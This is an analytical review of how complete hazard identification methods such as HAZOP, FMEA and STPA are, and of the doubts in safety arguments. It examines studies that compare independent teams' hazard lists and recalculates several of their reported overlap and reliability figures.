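# How complete hazard identification is, and what follows for the search for doubts in safety arguments

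## Hazard identification, safety arguments and the claim to have found everything

Hazard identification is the organised search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers do it before a chemical plant, an aircraft or a medical device goes into use, and before anyone estimates how likely each harm is. A hazard is a condition or event in the system that could lead to harm, such as a tank that overflows or a brake that fails to engage on landing. Designers and operators work from the resulting list, so they protect against an unlisted hazard only by luck. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

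In some industries the operator must also write a safety case, a document that sets out why the system is safe enough. For offshore oil and gas installations in Britain, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, describe its aim as showing that the risks to personnel are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further safety measure would cost grossly more than it was worth. The core of a safety case is a safety argument, the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim of safety. Those who write the argument also have to search for reasons why it might be wrong. The literature calls such a reason a defeater, though "doubt" is a plainer word.

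The search for hazards and the search for doubts in a safety argument both stop at some point, and someone then says, or lets readers assume, that nothing important is missing. That claim can end up being disputed in court. *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) observes that after an accident, people may question the quality of the hazard study, and lawyers may try to show that someone was negligent. The team can usually produce its worksheets and show that it followed the procedure, but how far this supports the claim that nothing important was missed depends on what the procedure does.

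### A HAZOP on a pipe and a tank

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, grew out of work at the chemical company ICI in 1963. A team from several disciplines, led by someone with no stake in the design, goes through the drawings of a plant. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* breaks the procedure into ten steps, which are easy to follow using the example of a pipe that carries liquid from a pump to a tank.

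The team divides the plant into sections and picks one part to study, here the pipe. It writes down the design intent, for example that the pipe delivers 50 litres a minute until the tank is nine-tenths full. It then combines a parameter, such as flow, with a guide word. The basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". "No" and "flow" together give the deviation "no flow". The team asks what could cause that deviation, what would follow from it and whether anyone needs to act, and it records the answers in a row of a worksheet. It repeats this with the other guide words, then moves on to pressure, temperature and other parameters, and then to the next part of the plant.

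| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Existing protection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Blockage; burst pipe; large leak; wrongly fitted valve; line isolated in error | Tank runs empty; liquid spills if the pipe has burst | Low-level alarm | Check whether anyone would notice a spill |
| More flow | Increased pumping capacity; higher suction pressure; cross-connection with another system; control fault | Tank overflows | None | Consider an automatic shut-off at high level |

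The causes in this small worksheet come from the lists that Haugen and Rausand give for the two deviations. The other columns are illustrative.

The deviations come out almost mechanically, since anyone who combines the same guide words with the same parameters gets the same ones, but the team has to think of the causes. A handbook from the US Department of Energy, DOE (2004), contains a partial example for a line that feeds liquid hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and potentially lethal chemical, to a vaporiser. The worksheet lists a closed valve, a plugged or frozen inlet and a ruptured line as causes of "no flow", but for "high flow" it lists "None". Yet nitrogen pressure pushes the liquid through this line, so a pressure regulator that let the nitrogen pressure climb looks like an obvious candidate. The row would look the same whether the analysts had good grounds to dismiss this cause or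 never thought of it.

DOE cautions that HAZOP teams typically do not look at occupational hazards, such as hot surfaces and rotating equipment, or at slow harms, such as noise and long-term chemical exposure. A team may also miss deviations if it examines too much equipment at once. Rushton and colleagues, who surveyed ten offshore operating companies, were also uneasy about start-up, shutdown and maintenance. These are likely to be more dangerous than normal running, and the companies differed in whether they studied them separately.

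### FMEA and STPA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the equipment. The team lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces the effect of each failure on the rest of the system. In the tank example, the inlet valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and the level sensor can read too low. For each failure, the team makes a worst-case estimate, assuming that the protection against it also fails.

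An FMEA team considers failures one at a time, so the method is poor at finding dangerous combinations, such as a sensor that reads low on the same day that debris blocks the overflow drain. According to DOE's *Limitations of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2004), teams also do not usually examine operator errors and rarely investigate harm that could arise while the system operates successfully. These are large gaps, since most accidents have a significant human or external contribution, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance.

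System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) rests on a different idea of how accidents happen. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that components can interact dangerously even when none of them has failed. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. The sensors on its legs that were meant to detect touchdown also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software registered these as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were expected, but the software requirements left them out. An FMEA team could have checked every component without finding a faulty one.

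An STPA has four steps. The analysts first settle which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a model of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. Next they take each command and ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe. Finally they work out how those circumstances could come about. For the third step the handbook has four categories:

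- nobody gives the command when it is needed (the tank is full and no signal closes the valve);
- someone gives it when it does harm;
- someone gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it goes on too long or stops too soon.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", which may well be right, but the claim covers only the categories. Each unsafe command on an STPA list also needs a context, such as "during a normal takeoff", and the analysts have to supply it. They can only examine commands that appear in their model, and they trace everything back to losses that somebody named at the start. The model also does not typically capture physical proximity or the spread of fire, so if a fire in a neighbouring building could reach the tank, the control diagram would give the analysts little reason to think of it.

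### Doubts about a keypad

In safety arguments, the corresponding search is called eliminative argumentation. People build confidence in a claim by listing doubts about it and removing them one by one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, take the idea from a philosophical tradition going back to Francis Bacon. They consider a successful test meaningless by itself, because it supports a claim only by removing doubts about it.

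Their example is a medical device with a keypad for entering settings. The claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. Someone can doubt such a claim in three ways.

A *rebutting* doubt is a counterexample to the claim itself. The paper gives three: a user may press two keys at once, different users may read the markings differently, or a single press may register twice.

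An *undermining* doubt is about the evidence. For example, the experts who found no ambiguous markings on the keypad may have reviewed an old version of the design, and the trial logs that contain no user errors may be inaccurate.

An *undercutting* doubt leaves the conclusion uncertain even when the evidence is sound. The logs may accurately record no errors, but only because there were too few trials to bring out every confusing situation, or because the people in the trials were not typical users.

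The most important doubt here is an undercutting one. The argument deals with the three design errors and concludes that keypad errors are under control. This conclusion depends on a rule, which Goodenough and colleagues write out: if the designers have mitigated all the *identified* design errors, then they have mitigated the entry errors that the keypad design causes. They attach to this rule the doubt that "not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified". So the question of completeness arises at the top level of even a textbook example with one keypad and three known problems. The same doubt applies to any safety argument that goes from "we dealt with every hazard on our list" to "the system is safe".

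The paper goes on to refine the doubt about ambiguous markings and does not return to this one, leaving open what evidence could remove it. The closest it comes is a smaller doubt of the same kind, that the expert review of the markings was deficient. The paper removes that doubt by claiming that the review followed accepted practice, and treats this claim as needing no further support. But evidence about how people searched does not show that they found everything, because reviewers can follow accepted practice and still overlook something.

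This scheme expresses confidence as a pair of numbers, "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts people have identified and i is the number they have removed. The claim that the keypad markings are unambiguous has a confidence of 4 out of 6, because two doubts remain, that the trial users were atypical and that the conditions of use were atypical. The pair is not a fraction or a probability, and neither number counts doubts that nobody has thought of.

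Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that people can in principle raise doubts for ever, and that newcomers to the approach find this disturbing. In practice, the people searching for doubts stop when they judge that no further doubt is credible. Goodenough and colleagues' map of the argument lets reviewers see and challenge that judgement.

### Two senses of "complete"

A hazard search can be complete in two senses. It is complete relative to the method's own checklist if the team applied every guide word to every part of the plant, or considered every failure mode it had listed. It is complete relative to the world if it missed no hazard that matters. An outsider can check the first kind of completeness from the paperwork. People affected by the system care about the second kind, which paperwork cannot establish.

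Rushton and colleagues say that one attraction of a HAZOP is its highly complete set of deviations, which leads "potentially" to a highly complete set of hazards. Much depends on the skill of the leader and the team. Even when every deviation is listed, the team may miss a cause or consequence of one of them. For example, a team can write "more flow" on the worksheet, discuss it conscientiously and never think of the cross-connection with another system.

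Adding guide words would help only a little. The standard set already seems exhaustive because it includes "other than", which in a sense covers everything the other words leave out, but is too broad to bring anything in particular to mind. Rushton and colleagues say such catch-all words are hard to consider adequately. The undercutting doubt about the keypad has the same weakness, because it is always a fair objection but doesn't help identify which design error is missing.

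For FMEA, the two senses coincide only under strict conditions. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *FMEA(C) limits* defends the method's reputation for being exhaustive, provided that the breakdown of the system omits no element and that the team knows every way each element can fail. The second condition assumes that the team already knows most of what the analysis is meant to find out.

Records of a search are mostly evidence about completeness in the checklist sense. In the offshore survey, some companies recorded only the items that called for action. Others recorded every hazard the team had found, including those the design already dealt with, and some made an entry for every guide word, even where the team had found no hazard. Fuller records are easier to review, but Rushton and colleagues warn that how much a team writes down does not correspond simply to how effective its HAZOP was. DOE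 suggests that a team may document a finished checklist "to help illustrate the completeness of the analysis", though the checklist probably can't do much more than illustrate it.

People who studied the methods early on already knew this. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) wrote that an analyst should know which types of hazard the search has found and which remain uninvestigated, and that a theoretical framework for discussing the problem had been missing. A few years later, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas traced many omissions to the search procedures, which resembled heuristics more than algorithms. Unlike those of an algorithm, the results of a heuristic depend on who applies it. This could be tested by having different people analyse the same system and comparing their lists of hazards.

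### Measuring a search without knowing the answer

Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis in the Chemical Industry*, proposed three measures of how good a hazard search is: reliability, coverage and validity. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, write them out as formulas. A fourth measure, overlap, is useful for comparing two hazard lists.

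Suppose two teams carry out separate HAZOPs of the tank installation. Team A lists 12 hazards and team B lists 10. Seven are on both lists, so the teams found 15 different hazards between them. Other analysts then study the same installation with other methods and find nine more. Five are hazards that a HAZOP ought to find, and four, such as noise and a hot surface, are outside its scope. Over the next ten years, eight hazards appear in the plant's incident reports, five of which the HAZOP teams had listed.

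| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards one team found ÷ all hazards found in the study | Team A: 12 ÷ 15 = 80%; team B: 10 ÷ 15 = 67% |
| Overlap | Hazards on both lists ÷ hazards on either list | 7 ÷ 15 = 47% |
| Coverage | Hazards the method found ÷ known hazards within its scope | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| Validity | Hazards in incident reports that the analysis had listed ÷ all hazards in incident reports | 5 ÷ 8 = 63% |

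The denominators differ because each measure compares the search with something different. Reliability concerns whether the result depends on who did the work, so it compares the search with what other people found in the same object. Coverage compares it with what other methods found, excluding anything the method was never meant to look for, such as a hot surface in the case of a HAZOP. Validity compares it with what went wrong in practice, as recorded in incident descriptions like those that Suokas and Pyy collected from process plants for *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*.

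The ideal denominator for measuring completeness is the total number of hazards in the system. Nobody knows this total, and if anyone did, the search would be unnecessary. Accidents do not supply it either because, as Caseley and colleagues remark, they may not have revealed every hazard even after a system has gone out of service. Whether the tank installation had 30 hazards or 60, the same lists and incident reports would give the same figures in the table.

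Each measure can also be misleading in its own way. Reliability depends on how many teams take part. If a third team joined the study and found five new hazards, team A's score would drop from 80% to 60% although its list had not changed. With only two teams, the average reliability can never fall below 50%, because the two scores always add up to 100% plus the overlap (here 80 + 67 = 100 + 47). Even two teams whose lists had nothing in common would average 50%, which would make their results look much better than they were.

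Coverage depends on how the method's scope is defined. If the four out-of-scope hazards are counted, it falls from 75% to 63% (15 ÷ 24). Validity is biased towards hazards that cause trouble often enough to appear in the records, whereas a rare catastrophe may not have happened yet. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a hazard that the team found and the designers removed will probably never appear in an incident report, so the team gets no credit for finding it.

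All four measures require counting, and it is not obvious what to count. One team may write "tank overflows" where another writes "valve sticks open" and "level sensor reads low". Suokas counted hazards, deviations and the underlying factors that contribute to accidents separately. Leveson and Thomas advise STPA analysts to list no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards and to leave component failures for later steps. Percentages from different studies therefore may not be comparable.

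Caseley and colleagues estimate the unknown total using capture-recapture, a technique from biologists, who tag some animals, release them, catch a second batch and count how many have tags. With two lists of hazards, the estimated total is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of hazards that appear on both. For teams A and B that gives 12 × 10 ÷ 7, or about 17, which would leave roughly two hazards that neither team found.

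The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find, and the second assumption is hard to believe. Caseley and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case in which one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20, all of them among the first team's 30. The formula estimates a total of 30, which implies that the first team found every hazard. But the second team may have found only the hazards that are easy to find. If two teams with the same training and blind spots produced identical lists, each would have an estimated reliability of 100%, and the estimated number of hazards still to find would be zero.

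## Separate teams analysing the same system

If a hazard list depends on who wrote it, two teams that analyse the same system independently will produce different lists. Few organisations test this, because they would have to pay for the same analysis twice. Most of the evidence comes from research projects, companies that operate the same process at several sites, and a defence customer that had two suppliers working on the same problem anyway.

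### Two contractors, one set of requirements

Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a mobile land platform, and the ministry paid both to develop their designs. Caseley and colleagues do not say what the equipment was. Both contractors worked from the same statement of user needs, applied the same safety standard and kept a hazard log, a running list of the hazards they identified. Both looked for hazards using HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects.

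The two safety teams were well matched. The ministry's assessor judged the main safety engineers on both teams to be competent practitioners. Contractor 1 spent 344 hours on the preliminary hazard list, the safety criteria and the initial safety case, and contractor 2 spent 350. These totals don't show how long either contractor spent looking for hazards, but a difference in total hours is unlikely to explain a difference in results.

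An independent safety auditor compared the two logs halfway through the phase. A different auditor compared them again at the end, without seeing the earlier results. The project later abandoned some optional enhancements to the equipment, so there are two sets of midpoint figures, with and without the hazards those enhancements would have brought.

| | Midpoint, with enhancements | Midpoint, without enhancements | End |
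|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| On either list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Overlap | 34% | 39% | 76% |
| Reliability, contractor 1 | 72% | 80% | 87% |
| Reliability, contractor 2 | 63% | 59% | 89% |

The percentages in the table follow from the counts. Caseley and colleagues give contractor 1's reliability at the midpoint with the enhancements as 60.6%, which must be a mistake, since 46 ÷ 64 is 72%. Their other reliability figures are correct.

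Without the enhancements, the midpoint reliabilities were 80% and 59%, but this measure is bound to overstate reliability when there are only two teams. Only 22 of the 56 hazards were on both lists. Another 23 were only on contractor 1's list, and the remaining 11 were only on contractor 2's.

The enhancements added one hazard to contractor 1's list and seven to contractor 2's, and none of the eight matched. Eight hazards are too few to support a strong conclusion, but the disagreement matters because the enhancements would probably have put the equipment in a higher risk class.

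By the end of the phase the overlap had nearly doubled, to 76%. From these counts, the capture-recapture formula, which assumes independent searches, gives an estimate of 11 or 12 hazards on neither list at the midpoint and about one at the end. Caseley and colleagues suggest that hazard identification had matured. It probably had, but the change of auditor may also have increased the overlap.

The two logs together held 78 entries at the midpoint and 81 at the end, yet the number of distinct hazards fell from 56 to 46 because the second auditor found 35 matches where the first had found 22. If contractor 1 simply deleted five hazards and contractor 2 simply added eight, the new entries could account for at most eight of the 13 extra matches. The other five would have to come from entries the contractors had reworded, or from an auditor who was more willing to treat two entries as the same.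 Real hazard logs change in messier ways, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that the second auditor was more lenient. Having both auditors compare the same pair of logs would have shown whether this was so.

The designs also differed, and a hazard that exists in only one design should appear on only one list. Caseley and colleagues explain some of the disagreement this way. This is in tension with their later argument that, because the user requirement was the same, the design was more likely to affect a hazard's severity, or how the contractor dealt with it, than whether anyone identified it. The more of the disagreement the designs explain, the less we can learn from the study about how well the contractors searched.

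Some of the gaps do seem to have been oversights. For instance, only contractor 1 listed exposure to excessive vibration, and only contractor 2 listed inadequate ventilation. At the end of the phase, the ministry told the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions. By then, the ministry's assessor had judged that both contractors' safety work exceeded the minimum requirement.

### When two entries are the same hazard

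Every figure for shared hazards depends on someone deciding which entries match. The comparisons in the defence study fell into four classes:

| Class | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equivalent wording and meaning | Inadvertent operation of a function | The same function inadvertently activated |
| 2. Different wording, clearly the same intent | Exposure to excessive noise | High audible noise level |
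| 3. One entry corresponds to several, or several to several | Stressful working environment; inadequate training; inadequate electronic manuals | Human error |
| 4. No match | Exposure to excessive vibration | (nothing) |

An experienced safety engineer can deal with the first two classes quickly, but the two entries in the noise example may not describe the same hazard. Contractor 1's wording covers harm to the operator's hearing. Contractor 2's could also cover an enemy hearing the equipment and locating the soldiers who use it, which is a separate and perhaps deadlier hazard. If contractor 2 did have that hazard in mind, counting the entries as a match may hide the fact that only one contractor had thought of it.

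The third class caused the most trouble because the overlap depends on how the auditor matches a vague entry. If "human error" matches all three of contractor 1's entries, the overlap is complete. If it matches only one, the overlap is one in three, and if the auditor decides that it is too vague to match any, the overlap is zero. Caseley and colleagues don't report how many of their matches were of this kind, but they note that the end-of-phase estimate relies on there being few of them.

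Vague entries also make a list look more complete than it is. "Human error" can match almost anything a person might do wrong, so a team that lists it will rarely seem to have missed a human hazard. Caseley and colleagues suggest that more specific entries, such as "inadequate training", may make it easier to identify controls.

The severity ratings give some further reason to doubt the matches. Of the 35 hazards that the second auditor matched, the contractors gave 23 the same severity. Seven were one grade apart, three were two grades apart, and two were three grades apart, with one contractor rating the hazard negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. But two entries that differ that much in severity may be different hazards with the same name.

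A comparison in a British hospital trust avoided the problem of different designs by having both teams examine the same process. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, recruited two teams of seven to carry out FMEAs on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. Hospital staff have to monitor blood levels of these antibiotics because too high a dose can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team included at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both had the same two facilitators and ground rules, and Shebl gave them the first and last steps of the process, which were deciding to start the drug and deciding whether to stop it.

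The teams agreed fairly well on how the process worked. One team's flowchart had eight main steps and the other's had ten, and both covered prescribing, giving and monitoring the drugs. They agreed much less on what could go wrong. Each team listed 50 failures, and Shebl found 17 that were on both lists.

Shebl reports the overlap as 17%, dividing the 17 shared failures by the combined total of 100 entries, which counts each shared failure twice. The two teams found 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), so the overlap is 17 ÷ 83, or 20%, and each team's reliability is 60%.

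Even the 20% overlap depends on some generous matching. The first team listed being unable to find a doctor to write the prescription. The second had three entries about doctors failing to write it, one for each basis on which they might prescribe. Shebl treated all four entries as one shared failure. The first team also listed giving the drug at the wrong rate and giving it by the wrong route, and Shebl matched both to the second team's single entry about not giving the drug correctly. The 17 matches therefore cover 18 entries on the first list and 19 on the second. Merging the duplicates makes little difference, leaving 80 different failures and an overlap of 21%.

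Stricter matching would lower the figure. Shebl paired "not checking" the results of a laboratory culture before treatment with "not sending" a sample for culture. These are different mistakes, and a hospital could prevent one without preventing the other.

The teams also ranked the failures by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores to get a risk priority number. No failure was in the top five on both lists. This was partly a difference in scoring, because three of these ten failures were on both lists. For example, both teams listed giving a dose at the wrong time, but one scored it 100 and the other scored it 576, which put it joint top of that team's list.

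A hospital that hired only one of these teams would have missed some failures because the team never mentioned them, and neglected others because the team mentioned them but did not pursue them. Both may affect a safety programme in much the same way, but only the first is a problem of hazard identification.

### Who is on the team, and where

Shebl thinks the make-up of the teams may explain some of the differences. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step in its flowchart. The other team had four pharmacists, and its flowchart included two pharmacy reviews. People seem to have seen the most detail in the parts of the process they worked in. This is hard to correct for, because Shebl could only work with people who had the time. Of the 70 healthcare professionals invited, 14 took part, and their availability largely determined which team they joined.

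More experienced analysts do not reliably produce longer lists of hazards. In one of the cases that Suokas studied in the 1980s, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. One case proves little, and a short list may reflect good judgement about what to leave out. But the case suggests that the analysts' experience is not enough on its own to support a claim that the list is complete.

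When a company runs the same process at several sites, each site usually has its own HAZOP, which provides a natural version of this experiment. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared the HAZOPs for two such processes. They found that a hazard was as likely to be recognised by only one site as by all of them.

This gives a rough reliability figure only under the strong assumption that every site has the same chance *p* of recognising any given hazard, whatever the other sites do. With *n* sites, the chance that exactly one recognises the hazard is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), and the chance that all do is *p*^*n*. These are equal when *p* is about 63% for three sites, 61% for four and 60% for five. Each site would then have been missing nearly four hazards in ten.

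The assumption is surely too simple, because some hazards are easier to spot than others. A mixture of hazards that everyone recognises and hazards that hardly anyone recognises would give the same result. A single figure of 60% would then be misleading, since a site would find nearly all of the obvious hazards and very few of the obscure ones.

Schmidt and Herbig concede that sister plants are rarely identical. One may have older valves, a different climate or a neighbour that the others lack, so a hazard that only one site's team identifies may exist only at that site. They also point out that HAZOP teams may differ in how they structure the study and in how they judge likelihood and consequences. They conclude that HAZOPs are not objective, and that the method's value lies in the discipline it imposes on a team and in how it documents the team's subjectivity.

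If that is right, a company with several sites can easily improve all its hazard lists by comparing them. The chemical company FMC did this, starting with its hydrogen peroxide plants around the world. Downes (2008), in *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants*, reports substantial benefits. Downes worked for FMC, but the claim is easy to believe given how often Schmidt and Herbig found hazards that only one site had recognised.

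### Agreement on the big events

The evidence so far makes hazard identification look rather haphazard, but the European project ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001, is more reassuring at first sight. Seven teams from different organisations, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO, each analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. The store had a refrigerated tank with room for 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks with room for 100 tonnes each. Ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline.

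The teams chose their own methods. Some used HAZOP or a related technique, some worked back from an accident to its possible causes, and some relied on checklists drawn from past accidents. The project therefore can't separate differences between teams from differences between methods. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the scenarios the teams selected differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

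This result is valuable, but it would be more useful with numbers. Lauridsen and colleagues don't report how many scenarios were on each list or how many the teams shared, and the detailed comparison remained an internal document. They compared only the scenarios that the teams selected. Most teams had already discarded those with the mildest consequences, so we may learn little about minor hazards from the comparison.

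The plant also made agreement easier, because it contained one main dangerous substance and the worst possible accident was a large release of it. The reference scenarios that the project later chose for all the teams to analyse were leaks, ruptures and disconnections of particular pipes, tanks and loading arms. A competent analyst with a drawing of the site could probably list most of them in an afternoon. Working out the causes of these failures, such as what would make a loading arm break, takes more imagination.

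The teams did differ on causes. To estimate how often each reference scenario would occur, they modelled sets of events that overlapped only partly. Their highest and lowest estimates for the loading arms were up to four orders of magnitude apart. Lauridsen and colleagues list the teams' different failure causes and different sources of failure data among the reasons for the spread. One team's estimate came mostly from causes other than mechanical failure and overpressure, such as the arm moving too far.

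Lauridsen and colleagues explain in a footnote that the agreement concerns the scenarios relevant to calculating the risk. They say it would be misleading to apply it to accident prevention, because the techniques differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and the corresponding preventive measures. Someone planning how far to build houses from the site may only need to know that a tank could rupture, while the person responsible for the tank also needs to know what could cause the rupture.

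It is also not obvious which events are the most important. The six teams that estimated probabilities all ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely of the reference scenarios. The seventh team instead counted how many independent things would have to go wrong, and ranked it among the most likely. All seven would have the rupture on their lists but could easily disagree about whether to spend money on it.

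ASSURANCE had a predecessor, the Benchmark Exercise on Major Hazard Analysis, which ran from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams from several European countries. It also seems to have concerned an ammonia store. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one team combined nuclear safety specialists from the Belgian firm Vinçotte with chemical safety staff from Solvay. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams' final results differed greatly, but that the organisers could not trace the sources of the differences in enough detail. Some of the differences may have come from the hazards the teams identified and some from their calculations, so the exercise is weak evidence about hazard identification.

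Suokas had found a similar divide between hazards and their causes when analysts carried out parallel HAZOPs. According to Caseley and colleagues' summary of his results, reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell to as low as 50% when the count included deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and determining factors (standing conditions that make an accident more likely).

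If one of two teams found 50% of the hazards they identified between them, the overlap could be anything from zero to 50% of that total. The teams may have found entirely different hazards, or the other team may have found all of the first team's hazards and as many again. We can't tell which from the published percentage alone, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to hire a second team.

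Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports much more favourable results. In its unpublished trials at several sites, two equivalent expert teams carried out HAZOPs of the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy gives no counts, does not explain how it matched the findings, and has an obvious commercial interest in a favourable result.

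Its definition of overlap may also differ from the one used here. If two teams had ten findings each and shared eight, many people would call that 80% overlap, but the shared findings would be 67% of the 12 different findings. For the major scenarios, two lists of 20 that shared 19 would have 19 of 21 different scenarios in common, or 90%.

Even on the less favourable reading, these results are far better than the hospital teams'. The consultancy attributes good results to experienced leaders, expert team members, accurate drawings and a separate study of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. None of Shebl's participants had taken part in an FMEA before. Quite possibly, well-prepared industrial teams agree on most things and beginners do not, but a trial with published lists would be better evidence.

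The consultancy's figures fit the pattern in ASSURANCE and in Suokas's work. Teams agree more about major accidents than about the many ways in which one could begin. Part of this difference is real, since a tank full of ammonia is hard to overlook, but part may come from how hazards are counted. "Release of ammonia" covers many causes, so two teams can both write it down after thinking of entirely different ones.

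### What a comparison can prove

Disagreement between two lists can prove that a search was incomplete, even when the total number of hazards is unknown. If one team lists a real hazard that the other does not, the second team missed it. Often both lists are incomplete. At the end of the defence study, five hazards were only on contractor 1's list and six were only on contractor 2's.

An unmatched entry proves an omission only if it is a hazard in both versions of the system, is more than a different wording of something on the other list, and is credible. The first condition is doubtful for rival designs and for plants on different continents. The last matters because a team that lists every remote possibility will make the other team look careless. Of these comparisons, the hospital study meets the first condition best, because the teams analysed one process in one trust, but Shebl did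 not establish that all 83 failures were worth listing.

The comparison also shows what a second team would add. In the hospital study, the second team added 33 failures to a list of 50. At the end of the defence study, adding contractor 2's log to contractor 1's would have lengthened the list from 40 to 46. These extra hazards are more useful than any percentage, because someone can check each one and act on those that are real.

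Comparing separate teams' analyses can reveal uncertainty that a team can't find by examining its own confidence. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier benchmark in which several teams estimated the reliability of the same system. Each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. That benchmark concerned probabilities, but there is little reason to expect people to be better at judging how many hazards they have missed.

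Agreement between lists is weaker evidence, because two teams can overlook the same thing. Neither hospital team listed failures to give a dose at all, although Shebl, Franklin and Barber found in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012) that these were the failures staff most often reported for the two drugs.

Agreement between teams would be stronger evidence of completeness if the teams had little in common. But to compare them fairly, researchers give them the same documents, the same boundaries and often the same method, so that any difference between their lists comes from the search. If a drawing omits a bypass pipe, every team that relies on it may overlook the bypass. In the defence study, both contractors followed the same standard and used HAZOP with checklists. The hospital teams worked under the same policies, with the same facilitators.

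In ASSURANCE, all seven teams had the same plant documents and shared the answers to one another's questions. Where information was missing, they adopted common assumptions. The organisers also excluded a detailed analysis of human and managerial factors from the project. Even a close match between the seven lists would not have been evidence that the teams had found the ways a tired unloading crew or a badly run maintenance department could cause a leak.

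## Experiments with analysts and comparisons of methods

Teams that use the same method may miss the same hazards, so an organisation that can pay for a second analysis might do better to have the second team use a different method. Whether this helps depends on how much the method, rather than the people, determines which hazards a team lists. Researchers would ideally test this by giving many comparable teams the same system to analyse, assigning the methods at random and comparing the resulting lists with a trusted one. That would be expensive, and most studies have used weaker designs.

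### Students with three methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, in which analysts start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, with two hours of training and two hours for the task. They applied each method to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system.

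The groups produced software safety requirements (things the software must do or avoid to keep the system safe) rather than hazards.

| Average per task | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define recall as the number of requirements found with one method, divided by the number found with all three. They had no outside list to compare with. The unrounded recall figures are 0.231, 0.326 and 0.443, which add up to exactly 1. That should happen only if no two groups found the same requirement, or if the total counted shared requirements more than once. The second explanation is much more likely. If so, "recall" is only each list's share of the three lists' combined length, and it doesn't show how much the lists overlapped.

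The STPA lists were still about a third longer than the FMEA lists, and took about a quarter more time. But the paper describes no check of whether the extra entries were worth having. The comparison of requirement types may also favour STPA, because the researchers sorted the requirements partly with a classification of control flaws by Leveson, who developed STPA.

Twenty-one students took part, most with little experience of safety analysis, and they produced only nine lists, three for each method. The experiment is some evidence that beginners write more with STPA, but it doesn't show which hazards they would miss by using only one method.

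### Two analysts and a car that brakes by itself

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, did match their lists. They studied a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA. Beer then did an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took roughly the same time.

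Sulaman listed 22 hazards using STPA and Beer listed 21 using FMEA, for a total of 30 different hazards. The paper reports that both methods found 13, only STPA found nine and only FMEA found eight. But in its matching table, two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the 13 matched hazards on Beer's list correspond to only 11 on Sulaman's. STPA therefore found 11 hazards that FMEA did not, and the overlap is 11 of 30, or 37%. The paper's percentages for types of hazard also fit 11 hazards found only by STPA, not nine.

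Some of the differences are ones we would expect from the methods. Three of the hazards found only with STPA involve the car braking when it doesn't need to, and one of STPA's four categories is a command that does harm when given. However, Sulaman and colleagues use false brake activation as an example when they explain how FMEA works, so an FMEA analyst could have found this kind of hazard too.

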